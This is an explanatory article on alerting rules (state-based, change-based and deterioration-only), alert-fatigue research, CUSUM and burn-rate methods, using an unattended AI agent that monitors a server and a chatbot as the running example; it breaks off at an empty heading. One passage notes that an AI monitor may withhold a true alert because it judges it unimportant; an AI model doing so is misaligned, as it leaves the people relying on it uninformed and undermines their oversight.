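# Alerting only when things get worse: change-based monitoring, alert fatigue and unattended AI monitors

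## Alerts on a state, alerts on a change, and alert fatigue

A monitor checks some condition and alerts a person when the condition is bad. Whoever sets it up has to decide what counts as bad and what the monitor should do when it finds the same problem again. Suppose a software agent checks a company's web server every two hours. At eight in the morning it finds that the server's security certificate, the file a browser uses to confirm that it has reached the right site, expired overnight, and it messages the engineer on duty. The certificate is still expired at ten and at noon. The engineer may be renewing it, may have put it off until Monday, or may never have seen the message, and nothing on the server shows which. A second message would only annoy an engineer who already knows about the certificate, but an engineer who missed the first message may have no other way to find out.

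### What each rule sends

A *state-based alert* goes out, and usually repeats, while a condition is bad. A *change-based alert* goes out only when the condition differs in either direction from a stored earlier value, the *reference point*. A *deterioration-only alert* is a change-based alert that goes out only when the condition is worse than the reference point. If *s* is the severity at the current check, with 0 for healthy, and *r* is the reference point, the state-based rule sends an alert when *s* > 0, the change-based rule when *s* ≠ *r*, and the deterioration-only rule when *s* > *r*.

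The table follows the server through six checks, with the previous check as the reference point.

| Check | Condition of the server | Severity | State-based | Change-based | Deterioration-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | 0 | – | – | – |
| 2 | Faulty: one certificate has expired | 1 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 3 | Still faulty | 1 | Alert | – | – |
| 4 | Worse: a second certificate has expired | 2 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
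| 5 | Partly recovered: the engineer has renewed one | 1 | Alert | Alert | – |
| 6 | Healthy | 0 | – | Alert | – |

The state-based and change-based rules each send four alerts here, and the deterioration-only rule sends two. This series is too short to show how much the rules differ when a problem lasts. If the engineer leaves one expired certificate alone for a week, the agent makes 84 checks. A state-based rule with no limit on repeats sends 84 messages, and each of the other two rules sends one.

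Rules that send fewer alerts make silence harder to interpret. Under the deterioration-only rule, the engineer gets no alert at checks 1, 3, 5 and 6, when the server is healthy, faulty, partly recovered and healthy again, respectively. An engineer who misses the alert at check 2 gets no other until something else breaks, so the certificate can stay expired indefinitely. The change-based rule reports the recovery, but it also sends nothing at check 3, when the server is faulty.

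### Two senses of unattended AI monitoring

Nobody watches the agent's readings as they come in, so the engineer knows only what the agent sends about the server. The choice of alert rule therefore matters more than it would in a control room, where an operator who doubts an alarm can check the gauge.

People use "unattended AI monitoring" to mean either monitoring by an AI system or monitoring of one. The agent in the example is the first kind. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys other systems of this kind, which filter, rank and group the alerts reaching the teams who guard an organisation's networks. As an example of the second kind, a bank could use a statistical test to track the error rate of its fraud-detection model from week to week.

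Using AI as a monitor has different weak points from monitoring an AI system. An AI monitor may withhold a true alert because it judges the alert unimportant, and a person who sees only the output can't easily notice. When an AI system is being monitored, the monitor may be a few lines of arithmetic that anyone can inspect, but the system's performance can be hard to measure. For example, a bank may learn only months later which payments were fraudulent. One installation can combine the two arrangements, with an AI agent that checks another AI system.

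### Alert fatigue and its two explanations

The usual reason for sending fewer messages is *alert fatigue*, the tendency of people who receive many alerts, especially false, uninformative or repeated ones, to respond to them less. Hospitals and industrial plants call it alarm fatigue. Definitions differ in how much of the cause they include. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, quote one that makes repetition the cause, defining fatigue as a physician's declining response to a particular type of alert under repeated exposure. Ndichu and colleagues define it by its symptoms. A security team has alert fatigue when too many alerts go without any decision, when analysts label too many harmless alerts as attacks, or when accuracy falls too far below its level at the start of the shift, with each site setting its own limits. The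 20 hospital doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) used the term more loosely, connecting it with irrelevant alerts, bad timing and too much information.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) finds two explanations behind the varying definitions of alert fatigue. The first is *cognitive overload*. People receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and every uninformative alert adds to what they must search through to find the ones that matter. The second is *desensitisation*. People respond most strongly to an alert when they first notice it, and less with each further exposure as they grow used to it.

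Overload and desensitisation can both affect the same person, but they have different remedies. If overload is the main cause, the remedy is to remove uninformative alerts or lighten the work around them. If desensitisation is the main cause, an organisation can retire its older alerts or change how they look so that they seem new again. A certificate message that changed colour every few days might catch the eye of an engineer who had stopped noticing it, but it would not help an engineer with two hundred messages to sort, who would still have to read it and put it aside.

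A change-based rule can help under either explanation, because it removes messages that contain no new information and leaves longer gaps between the rest. The benefit may extend to other alerts. Légat and colleagues note that fatigue from one type of alert may also reduce people's response to other types. If so, 84 messages about a certificate could make the engineer less attentive to a failing disk.

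### Experiments on false alarms and on pace

Much of the laboratory evidence people cite for alert fatigue concerns false alarms, in which the monitor reports a problem that does not exist. All 84 messages about the certificate, however, are true. The two cases are easy to confuse because in both the recipient can learn that a message seldom calls for action.

False alarms are common wherever real problems are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and one event in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million events, it flags 99 of the 100 attacks and about 10,000 harmless events, so roughly one alert in a hundred is true. Ndichu and colleagues cite an even lower rate from one security operations centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

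The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote in 1984 of a "cry wolf" effect, which later experimenters have observed as both fewer and slower responses to alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern that psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

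Matching is a poor strategy when a person has no other clue about which alarms are real. With the alarms that are true 75% of the time, someone who answers three-quarters of them at random makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and ignores a quarter of the real problems. Answering every alarm would raise the share of right choices to 75%, with no real problems ignored.

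The experiment by Bliss and colleagues gives no direct reason to stop repeating a true alert, because it varied whether the alarms were true and did not test whether people treat old news like a false alarm. The certificate messages are 100% reliable, so a person who matched their response rate to reliability would answer every one. The result applies here only if "true" means "calls for something that nobody has yet done", in which case 83 of the 84 messages count as false for an engineer who read the first. That reading is plausible, and Ancker and colleagues adopt a version of it when they use repeated alerts as a stand-in for uninformative ones.

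People can also trust a poor monitor too much. They depend on an automated aid less as it becomes less reliable, but below a reliability of around 0.75 they may keep depending on it even where they would do better to ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's 2007 synthesis of research on imperfect diagnostic automation, together with work by Maltz and Shinar, for this threshold.

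Researchers divide this kind of dependence into compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. A deterioration-only monitor is silent most of the time, so its users depend heavily on reliance. Excessive trust is the more worrying error in that case, because a person who reads too much into silence will not check the server.

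The pace of alerts may contribute to overload separately from their quality, but the two effects are hard to distinguish because removing irrelevant alarms usually slows the stream as well. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, tested the two separately. Forty-five people, in nine groups of five, sorted alarm messages on a scrolling screen into targets and non-targets, and compared pairs of rotated figures when they had time to spare. Targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages, and a new message appeared every one, four or eight seconds. The share of targets made no significant difference to how well people detected them, but the pace did. People who received a message every second did worse than those who received one every four or eight seconds, and performance did not differ between the two slower rates.

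The experiment had only five people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of the share of targets. It also did not include repeated notices of a known problem. It does support a limit on pace, because detection suffered at one message a second. An agent that writes once every two hours is far below that rate, and it would take 7,200 such agents writing to the same engineer to reach it.

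Stanton and colleagues also worry that cutting alarms deprives operators of information they use. They cite a 1989 comparison in which Sanquist and Fujita tested a control-room display with logic that removed 80% of the alarms. Operators with that display took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. But the new display also colour-coded its alarms, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing alarms.

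### Experiments on repeated warnings

Desensitisation to alerts is an example of what psychologists call *habituation*, a decreased response to repeated stimulation. Computer-security researchers have measured it directly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an early brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning and fell further after that.

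The same research group then ran a longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), which put 15 people in a scanner on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were *polymorphic*, meaning their appearance changed from one showing to the next, with a red background, an added symbol, or a jiggling or zooming animation. Twenty pictures of software were new each day, as a baseline for telling habituation from tiredness.

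Brain responses weakened with repetition, both within each day and from day to day. Participants' eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not fully, and it declined more slowly for the polymorphic warnings. The overnight recovery is the most relevant finding for change-based alerts, because it suggests that people become somewhat more attentive to a message when they haven't seen it for a while.

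Because people can notice a warning without acting on it, Vance and colleagues added a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students chose and installed three apps each weekday on their own phones, from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a screen listed what the app would be allowed to do. The instructions told students to refuse any app with one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. Students saw fewer than five of these screens a day on average, but the rate at which they refused the dangerous apps still fell from 87% to 64%. It fell to 55% among students whose warning screen always looked the same, and to 76% among those with polymorphic screens.

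The field result reflects both habituation and something close to false alarms. Only about a third of the 7,248 screens listed a dangerous permission, so the students mostly practised accepting. Accepting a dangerous app also had no bad consequences, and Vance and colleagues concede that "crying wolf" could explain part of the decline. They reply that neither group faced consequences, yet the decline was smaller in the group with changing screens. This is good evidence that habituation played a part, but it leaves open what caused the 11-percentage-point fall that occurred even with changing screens, about a third of the 32-point fall in the other group.

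Neither experiment reproduces the engineer's situation, because no participant received a second notice about a problem they already knew of and had left unresolved. The scanner study repeated identical warnings, but there was no actual hazard for anyone to remove. In the field study the hazards were supposed to be real, but each screen concerned a new app and required a new decision. The clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied are a closer match, because the repeated reminders concerned the same patient. Clinicians there accepted fewer reminders where more of them were repeats, although their response to newly introduced reminders did not weaken over time.

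## How a monitor decides that something has got worse

A deterioration-only alert goes out when *s* > *r*, so which changes trigger one depends on the earlier value used as the reference point *r*. For the web server, *r* was the value from the previous check, which works well because certificates expire one at a time and each expiry raises the severity by a whole step. Other things get worse too gradually for this to work. Suppose the same agent also tests the company's help-desk chatbot every two hours with a fixed set of 500 questions and records the percentage of correct answers as a quality score. If the chatbot gets two more questions wrong at every check, the score drops by only 0.4 points each time, but after 100 checks, a little over eight days, it has dropped by 40 points.

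### Five reference points

An agent that compares each score with the *previous reading* stores only one number and catches any sudden drop. But a single reading may be high or low by chance, and an ordinary score after an unusually good one looks like a decline. Comparing each score with a *rolling average* of past scores reduces that problem.

Both references move with the score, which is useful when the normal level changes for good reasons. Matson's *Alerting 101*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, recommends alerts on recent change for measures whose normal range is hard to define, such as the number of users of a growing web app. A disk that is 98% full is a problem no matter how full it was yesterday, and the guide recommends a fixed threshold for the percentage of free disk space.

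The *last reported value* is the score in the most recent message to the engineer. It stays the same between messages, however many checks the agent makes. The OPC Foundation's *DataChangeFilter*, part of a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, works this way. It generates a notification when the current value differs by more than a set amount from the last value the monitor put in its outgoing queue.

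If the reference is the *worst value so far*, only a new low counts as worse. A *fixed baseline* is a chosen score that stays the same until someone changes it, such as the chatbot's score on the day it went into service. A floor, such as "never below 80", is a fixed baseline with the margin already subtracted. Fixed baselines need upkeep, because a harmless change in the test questions could put the chatbot permanently below the floor. A baseline taken on a bad day also makes that day's faults look normal.

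A monitor can also lose its reference. If it restarts with nothing stored and takes the first new score as its reference, a chatbot whose score has already fallen to 60 looks healthy. The risk is greatest for monitors that don't keep the reference as a number in a database, such as a language-model agent whose only record of the last check is the text it has kept.

### A slow decline under each rule

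In this example, the chatbot's score starts at 95 and falls by 0.4 points at each check for 100 checks. The agent alerts when the score is more than 5 points below the reference point or, if it uses a floor, when the score is below 80.

Comparing each reading with the previous one would never produce an alert, even if the decline continued until the chatbot got every question wrong, because each drop is only 0.4 points.

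The rolling average takes more working out. Let *x*(*t*) be the score at check *t* and *b*(*t*) the baseline after that check. The agent updates the baseline by the rule

*b*(*t*) = (1 − *a*) *b*(*t* − 1) + *a* *x*(*t*)

where *a* is the weight of the newest score. With *a* = 0.1, the latest seven scores make up just over half of the average.

At check *t* the agent compares the new score with the baseline as it stood before the update, so the gap is *g*(*t*) = *b*(*t* − 1) − *x*(*t*). Updating the baseline moves it a fraction *a* of the way towards the score, which leaves a gap of (1 − *a*) *g*(*t*). By the next check the score has fallen by another *r* points. (From here on *r* is the rate of decline, not the reference point.) The new gap is therefore

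*g*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *a*) *g*(*t*) + *r*

Each update removes *a* *g* from the gap *g*, and each new fall adds *r*, so the gap stops growing when *g* = *r*/*a*. If the baseline starts at the same level as the score, the gap after *t* checks is (*r*/*a*)(1 − (1 − *a*)^*t*), which rises towards *r*/*a* but never exceeds it. So if *r*/*a* is below the margin *d*, the agent never sends an alert, however long the decline lasts.

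For the chatbot, *r*/*a* is 0.4/0.1 = 4 points, below the margin of 5. By the hundredth check the score is 55, but the baseline has followed it down to 59. (An agent that updates the baseline before comparing finds an even smaller gap, *r*/*a* − *r*, or 3.6 points.)

By the same condition, the slowest decline this rule can catch is *a* × *d*, or 0.5 points a check. A decline of 0.6 points a check does trigger an alert, but not until check 18, after the score has fallen 10.8 points. Halving *a* to 0.05 would catch the original decline at check 20, with the score at 87, but the baseline would then take about twice as long to settle after a harmless change of level.

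If the agent compares each score with the last one it reported, the small losses add up until they exceed 5 points, which takes 13 checks (13 × 0.4 = 5.2). The agent then sends an alert and takes the new score as its reference. Over 100 checks it sends seven alerts, at scores from 89.8 down to 58.6.

Comparing each score with the worst value so far can give either result, depending on when the agent updates that value. In a steady decline, every score is a new low. If the agent records each new low as it occurs, it is comparing each score with the previous one, and no drop crosses the margin. If it updates the record only when it sends an alert, it again sends seven alerts.

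| Rule | Alerts in 100 checks | First alert |
|---|---|---|
| Previous reading, margin 5 | 0 | – |
| Rolling average (*a* = 0.1), margin 5 | 0 | – |
| Worst reading so far, margin 5 | 0 | – |
| Last reported value, margin 5 | 7 | Check 13, score 89.8 |
| Fixed baseline of 95, margin 5, one alert on crossing | 1 | Check 13, score 89.8 |
| Floor of 80, one alert on crossing | 1 | Check 38, score 79.8 |
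| Floor of 80, state-based | 63 | Check 38, score 79.8 |

Comparing with the last reported value works best here. As long as every message arrives, the engineer's latest figure is never more than 5 points too high. With a single alert on crossing the floor, the engineer doesn't learn of the further fall from 79.8 to 55. The state-based rule reports that fall in 63 messages, most of which differ from the one before by less than half a point.

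Real scores also vary by chance, which the example leaves out. An unlucky low score can set off an alert early and become the new reference, which delays the next alert. Chance variation can also trigger the rules that give no alerts in the table, but the engineer could not rely on getting such an alert.

### Recovery and relapse

The score in the example only falls. If the score can also rise, a change-based monitor reports the improvements, so its reference (the last reported value) goes back up too. A deterioration-only monitor never reports improvements, so its reference can only go down and is always the worst value reported so far.

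Comparing each new value with the worst so far causes trouble when a problem partly or fully recovers and then returns. Suppose three of the server's certificates expire and the agent sends an alert at severity 3. The engineer renews two of them, and the severity falls to 1. A week later two others expire, and the severity returns to 3. The engineer reasonably thinks only one certificate is expired, but the agent sends nothing because 3 is no worse than the earlier peak. The same happens if the engineer renews all of them and three more expire the next month.

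Clearing the record whenever the server is fully healthy solves the second of these cases but not the first. Lowering the reference at every improvement solves both, but it amounts to comparing each reading with the previous one, so a fault that comes and goes triggers an alert each time it returns. A compromise is to lower the reference only after the improvement has lasted for several checks. The monitor would then alert the engineer to a relapse after a quiet week but not to one within hours.

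Monitoring products differ in how they handle a problem that gets worse after the first alert. VirtualMetric's *Alerts* describes a system that keeps at most one open alert for each combination of rule and machine. If the rule triggers again at a higher severity, the system raises the open alert's severity and adds a line to its timeline instead of creating a new alert. A trigger at the same or a lower severity only updates a time and a count, so the alert shows the highest severity reached since it opened. An engineer who read the alert when it was "Medium" may have to open it again to find that it is now "Critical".

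VMware's Aria Operations for Applications software can notify different people at each level of severity. In VMware's example, a processor load above 4,000 notifies the people assigned to the lowest level, and a load above 6,000 notifies those at all three levels. If the load then falls to between 5,000 and 6,000, the people at the top level are told that the alert has been resolved, and those at the lower levels are told that it has been updated. The software therefore reports partial recovery as well as deterioration.

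An Amazon CloudWatch alarm has only three states: OK, ALARM and INSUFFICIENT_DATA. According to AWS's *Alarm actions*, most actions happen only when the alarm changes state, and CloudWatch does not repeat them if the condition persists for hours or days. A problem can therefore get much worse while the alarm stays in ALARM, without triggering a second message. To be notified of the change, an engineer would have to set up another alarm with a more extreme threshold.

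A single number for severity can also hide a new fault behind an old one. In Hitachi's *Triggers for sending alarms*, a monitor watches two disks, C and D, and treats less than 10% free space as abnormal. When C runs low, the monitor sends an alarm. When D also runs low, it sends nothing, because the alarm as a whole is already in the abnormal state. Another setting tracks each disk separately and reports the second one. The same could happen with the certificates even if the agent counted them correctly. If the engineer renews one on the day another expires, the severity stays at 1 although the problem is new.

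Products also differ in whether they report the end of a problem. According to Google Cloud's *Behavior of metric-based alerting policies*, a policy created through the programming interface sends a notice when the condition stops being met, but one created through the web console does so only if someone has turned that on. An engineer who hears nothing more after an alert therefore needs to know how the policy was set up to tell whether the problem has ended.

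### Deadbands and waiting periods

The five-point margin in the chatbot example is a *deadband*. The OPC Foundation defines the term as a permitted range within which changes in a value trigger no notification, and says its purpose is to keep noisy signals from causing needless updates. As the worked example shows, the unreported loss can't exceed the width of the deadband if the monitor compares each reading with the last reported value, but the deadband doesn't limit it if the monitor compares with the previous reading or a rolling average.

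A deadband can also separate the level that raises an alert from the level that clears it. Suppose the chatbot's score goes 81, 79, 81, 79, 81, 79. An agent that alerts each time the score falls below the floor of 80 sends three alerts. If it considers the problem over only when the score reaches 83, it sends one. But if the score then climbs to 82 for a week and drops to 70, the agent sends nothing, because by its rule the first problem never ended. A wide deadband makes missed relapses like this more likely.

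Many monitors raise an alert only after a condition has lasted for a certain period. Google Cloud calls this period a retest window and restarts it whenever a single measurement is back within the limit. VMware uses separate periods for raising and clearing an alert, so a system can raise an alert after five minutes of bad measurements and clear it after ten minutes of good ones.

Waiting works badly with problems that come and go. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's Site Reliability Workbook, gives the example of a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten. An alert that requires ten minutes of continuous trouble never goes out, even though each failure uses up almost 12% of the service's allowed monthly downtime. The wait is also the same however severe the fault, so a monitor with a one-hour wait takes an hour to report a total outage.

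### CUSUM, a test that adds up small shortfalls

A deadband ignores every change that stays within its margin. With a margin of 5, ten scores in a row that are each three points low would trigger no alert, although such a run is unlikely to be chance. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, adds the shortfalls together. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting industrial production. The lecture slides *SPC slides 7* explain its advantage over older charts, which judge each reading by itself and so ignore any pattern across recent readings.

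The test needs two numbers from a period when the process was healthy: the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures the usual size of chance variation. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* first converts each reading to a distance from the mean in standard deviations:

*y*(*t*) = (*x*(*t*) − μ) / σ

For a measure that gets worse as it falls, the running total is then

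*C*(*t*) = max[0, *C*(*t* − 1) − *y*(*t*) − *k*]

and the monitor sends an alert when *C*(*t*) exceeds a limit *h*. (A second total, with the sign of *y* reversed, catches rises.) The allowance *k* comes off at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't add up. People usually set it to half the shift they want to detect quickly. The total can't go below zero, so a long healthy period doesn't build up credit that would hide a later decline.

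Suppose the chatbot's healthy scores have a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 2, and the monitor uses the common settings *k* = ½ and *h* = 5. In the steady decline of 0.4 points a check, the total stays at zero for two checks and then rises through 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.5, 3.6, 4.9 and 6.4. It passes the limit of 5 at check 10, three checks earlier than any rule in the table above. The score is then 91, still within the five-point margin.

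The usual way to compare such tests is by *average run length*, the average number of readings before an alert. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. The textbook chapter compares a CUSUM with a chart that alerts when any single reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

| Shift in the mean | Single-reading limit of 3σ | CUSUM with *k* = ½, *h* = 5 |
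|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 readings | 465 readings |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5σ | 1.0 | 1.7 |

With a check every two hours, this CUSUM gives one false alarm about every 39 days and finds a shift of one standard deviation in about 21 hours. The single-reading limit takes more than three and a half days to find the same shift and gives more false alarms. But it finds very large shifts slightly faster, and the chapter notes that people often run the two together for this reason.

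Lowering the limit *h* shortens the delay in detecting a shift but causes more false alarms. By a standard approximation, going from 5 to 4 would cut the average delay for a one-σ shift from about 10 readings to about 8, but false alarms would come about every 170 readings instead of every 465. Two other changes have smaller drawbacks. A deterioration-only monitor can keep just the total for the bad direction, which halves the number of false alarms. The total can also start at *h*/2 instead of zero, a "head start" that Lucas and Crosier proposed in 1982. This reduces the delay for a one-σ shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms shrinks only from 465 readings to 430. The head start helps only if the process is already off target when the test begins, so it is best suited to checking whether a repair has just worked.

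The CUSUM catches a slow decline because its mean μ stays fixed, and it would lose much of that ability if someone kept recalculating μ from recent scores. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, described in the same chapter, uses the same formula as the rolling average in the chatbot example. But it compares the average with the fixed healthy mean, whereas the chatbot's monitor compared each new score with the average. With suitable settings, the EWMA chart finds a one-σ shift as quickly as the CUSUM, in about 10 readings, for the same rate of false alarms. Averaging is therefore fine when the standard stays fixed, and the chatbot's rule fails because it uses the rolling average as the standard.

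The run lengths also assume that μ and σ are known exactly and, as usually calculated, that readings are independent and normally distributed. People who monitor deployed models often can't make these assumptions, so they use other sequential tests with weaker ones.

A CUSUM also doesn't determine how often to tell people about a decline. If the agent resets the total to zero after each alert, the chatbot's decline produces further alerts at checks 13, 16 and 18, then at every second check up to check 28, and at every check after that. The CUSUM then behaves like a state-based alert and needs a limit on repeats, as all such alerts do.

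### Burn-rate alerts

Companies that run large websites add up small failures differently. They start from a *service-level objective* (SLO), a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The remaining 0.1% is the *error budget*, the share of requests that may fail. For a service with steady traffic, it equals about 43 minutes of total outage a month.

Google's chapter first shows why a simple state-based rule doesn't suit such a target. If a rule alerts whenever more than 0.1% of requests have failed in the last ten minutes, an engineer could get 144 alerts every day, ignore them all and still meet the target. Ten minutes at that failure rate uses only 0.02% of the monthly budget.

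The chapter's solution uses the *burn rate*, which is the actual error rate divided by the rate that the target allows. At a burn rate of 1 the service uses up its budget in exactly 30 days, and at a burn rate of 10 it does so in three. To turn this into an alert, the engineers decide what share of the budget is worth a message and over what period, and calculate

threshold = share of budget × (30 days / length of window)

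Spending 2% of the budget in one hour, for example, takes a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4.

A single threshold can miss serious losses that stay just below it. If the only alert is for using 5% of the budget in one hour, its threshold is a burn rate of 36. A service with a constant burn rate of 35 never triggers it, although it uses up the whole month's budget in 20.5 hours. Google therefore recommends monitoring several time windows at once, with a page (an immediate call to the engineer on duty) for fast losses and a ticket (a task for the next working day) for slow ones.

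| Share of budget | Long window | Short window | Burn-rate threshold | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | Page |
| 10% | 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | Ticket |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Ticket |

An alert goes out only when the error rate is above the threshold in both windows. The long window confirms that the loss is large enough to matter, and the short one, a twelfth as long, confirms that it is still going on. In Google's example of ten minutes with 15% errors, the one-hour average stays above the threshold for an hour after the errors stop, but the five-minute average drops below it after five minutes and ends the alert. Ending the alert quickly is important because a monitor that sends a message only when an alert begins can't announce a second outage while the first alert is still active.

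With all four windows in place, the service with a burn rate of 35 triggers a page after about 25 minutes. The three-day window detects slow decline. If a service starts with no errors and its error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, each hour looks almost the same as the one before. After eleven and a half days, the average over the last three days passes 0.1% and the engineer gets a ticket. By then the service has used 22% of its monthly budget, and it would take another 13 days to use the rest.

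Like the CUSUM, the burn-rate method adds up failures against a fixed standard, so it can detect even a gradual decline. It doesn't count failures older than its longest window, but its threshold is a share of something the company cares about, which is easier to discuss than a number of standard deviations. By design, it produces no alert for a decline that stays within the target, so someone who wants early notice of any worsening would need a different rule.

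The method also needs plenty of data. Google gives the example of a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, where one failed request uses 13.9% of the monthly budget and pages the engineer at once. An agent that checks a server every two hours has even less data, with only 360 checks in 30 days. A 99.9% target would allow it about a third of one failed check. A 95% target would allow 18, but a one-hour window would still often contain no check at all. Google's remedies for quiet services include generating artificial requests, combining related services and choosing a looser target. If the target is as loose as 90%, though, even a total outage uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour, which is too little to reach the first threshold in the table.

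### Missed messages and repeats

Some alerts don't reach the engineer. Google Cloud warns that delivery isn't guaranteed on channels such as SMS and Slack, a workplace chat service, and a message that arrives may still go unread.

Suppose the engineer misses 20% of messages. With a deterioration-only rule, an expired certificate produces one message, so the engineer has a 20% chance of not hearing about it until something else breaks. If the agent repeats the message and the engineer misses each one independently, the chance of missing both of two messages is 0.2² = 4%, and the chance of missing all of three is 0.2³ = 0.8%.

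That calculation is too optimistic, because the reasons for missing one message often apply to the next. The engineer may be on holiday, the phone number may be out of date, or a filter may be moving the agent's emails to a folder that nobody opens. Suppose half of the misses have a lasting cause. Then 10% of the time the engineer misses every message, and the rest of the time each message has a one-in-nine chance of being missed, which keeps the overall rate at 20%. The chance of missing three messages in a row is about 10.1%, more than twelve times the earlier figure, and further repeats hardly reduce it unless they go to a different person or through a different channel.

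Repeating an alert can make people more likely to miss it, given the habituation that Vance and colleagues found. People may be less likely to read the tenth message about a certificate than the first.

Measuring from the last reported value also helps when an engineer misses an alert, because a continuing decline triggers further alerts. An engineer who misses the chatbot alert at a score of 89.8 gets another at 84.6. But the engineer then first hears of the decline after a loss of 10.4 points instead of 5.2, because the monitor has started measuring from a value the engineer never saw. The OPC Foundation faced a related question when it wrote its standard. An earlier wording used the last value "sent" as the reference, and a reviewer asked what that meant for a monitor that takes a reading every tenth of a second but delivers its results once a second. The revised wording refers to the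 last value placed in the queue, so the reference moves before anything has been delivered.

Instead of sending a single message about a problem or one at every check, a monitor can send reminders at a set *repeat interval* until the problem is fixed. Alertmanager, the part of the free monitoring system Prometheus that sends out notifications, has a setting for this. Prometheus' *Configuration* gives a default of four hours and suggests about three hours or more. If a certificate stays expired for a week, a four-hour interval means 42 messages instead of the 84 that the agent would send at every check, and a daily interval means seven. An engineer who misses one message has to wait a full interval for the next. Someone choosing an interval can estimate how long the problem could safely go unnoticed, then make the interval short enough to allow for two or three missed messages within that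 time.

In practice the repeat interval is approximate. Alertmanager groups related alerts and by default waits five minutes before reporting additions to a group. A comment in Red Hat's *Clarify meaning of repeat_interval setting in Alertmanager config* explains that the timing of repeats depends on this group interval. Alertmanager also sends a message again if it has deleted its record of the first one. This extra message is safer than the silence that can follow when a deterioration-only monitor loses its reference point.

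Alertmanager starts the interval after it has sent a message successfully, even if nobody has read it. Nothing on the server shows whether the engineer knows about the problem, so a monitor can ask for an acknowledgement. In VirtualMetric's system, an engineer can mark an alert as acknowledged, and the software records who did so and when. If a monitor repeats each alert only until someone acknowledges it, an engineer who knows about the certificate can stop the reminders, while one who missed the message gets another. People can still acknowledge an alert by reflex, or acknowledge it and forget. Repeating acknowledged alerts at a much longer interval would remind those who forget.

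### Silence and watchdog signals

All of these rules work only while the monitor is running. If the agent crashes, the engineer gets no messages, just as when the server is healthy. The fewer alerts a monitor normally sends, the longer a crash can go unnoticed. If a state-based rule has been sending repeated messages about a standing condition, the engineer may at least notice that they have stopped.

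The remedy is a *watchdog signal*, a regular message whose only purpose is to show that the monitor is running. The agent could send one after every check to a separate program that alerts the engineer if five hours pass without one. The checks are two hours apart, so this allows for one late or lost signal. The signals should not go directly to the engineer, who would get twelve messages a day with no news and would probably stop reading them. Alertmanager setups usually use an alert named Watchdog whose condition is always true. A sample configuration in Red Hat's *unsuitable repeat_interval samples in alertmanager* routes this alert separately from ordinary alerts.

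The receiving program only needs to alert when expected data fails to arrive, and many monitoring systems can do this. Google Cloud calls it a metric-absence condition. Matson recommends alerting in the same way when a scheduled job, such as a nightly one, has not finished.

A working monitor still needs a rule for missing data, because the system it watches can stop sending data. Google Cloud lets users choose whether missing data leaves an open alert unchanged, counts as a violation, or counts as healthy and closes the alert. VMware's software resolves an alert if no data arrives during the entire period for clearing it, so a server that reports high load and then crashes could trigger an alert followed by a notice that the alert has been resolved. VMware offers a separate alert for missing data, but someone has to set it up.

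A watchdog signal tests only the parts of the system it passes through. If it goes straight from the agent to the receiving program, it shows that the agent is running but not that the agent's messages reach the engineer's phone. Sending it by the same route as real alerts tests more of that route. The receiving program should run on different equipment from the agent, or a single power failure could stop both. The signal also doesn't show whether the agent's judgement is sound. An agent that compares the chatbot with a rolling average can miss a fall in the score from 95 to 55 and still send its watchdog signal on time after each of the 100 checks.

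## Control-room alarms in process plants

Operators in refineries, chemical works and power stations run the plant from a control room, using screens that show readings from many instruments. Each alarm compares one reading with a limit, such as 80% for the level in a tank. Because operators are on duty around the clock and can look up any reading, an alarm doesn't have to convey everything in one message. Control engineers have therefore been able to combine a state-based rule with a change-based one.

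Two closely related standards set out the arrangement. The International Society of Automation, a professional body for control engineers, issued ISA-18.2 in 2009. The International Electrotechnical Commission used it as a basis for IEC 62682, which it published in 2014 and revised in 2022. Schliemann-Haug (2024), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, notes that both standards also drew on a guide first published in 1999 by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of that guide.

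### The alarm cycle

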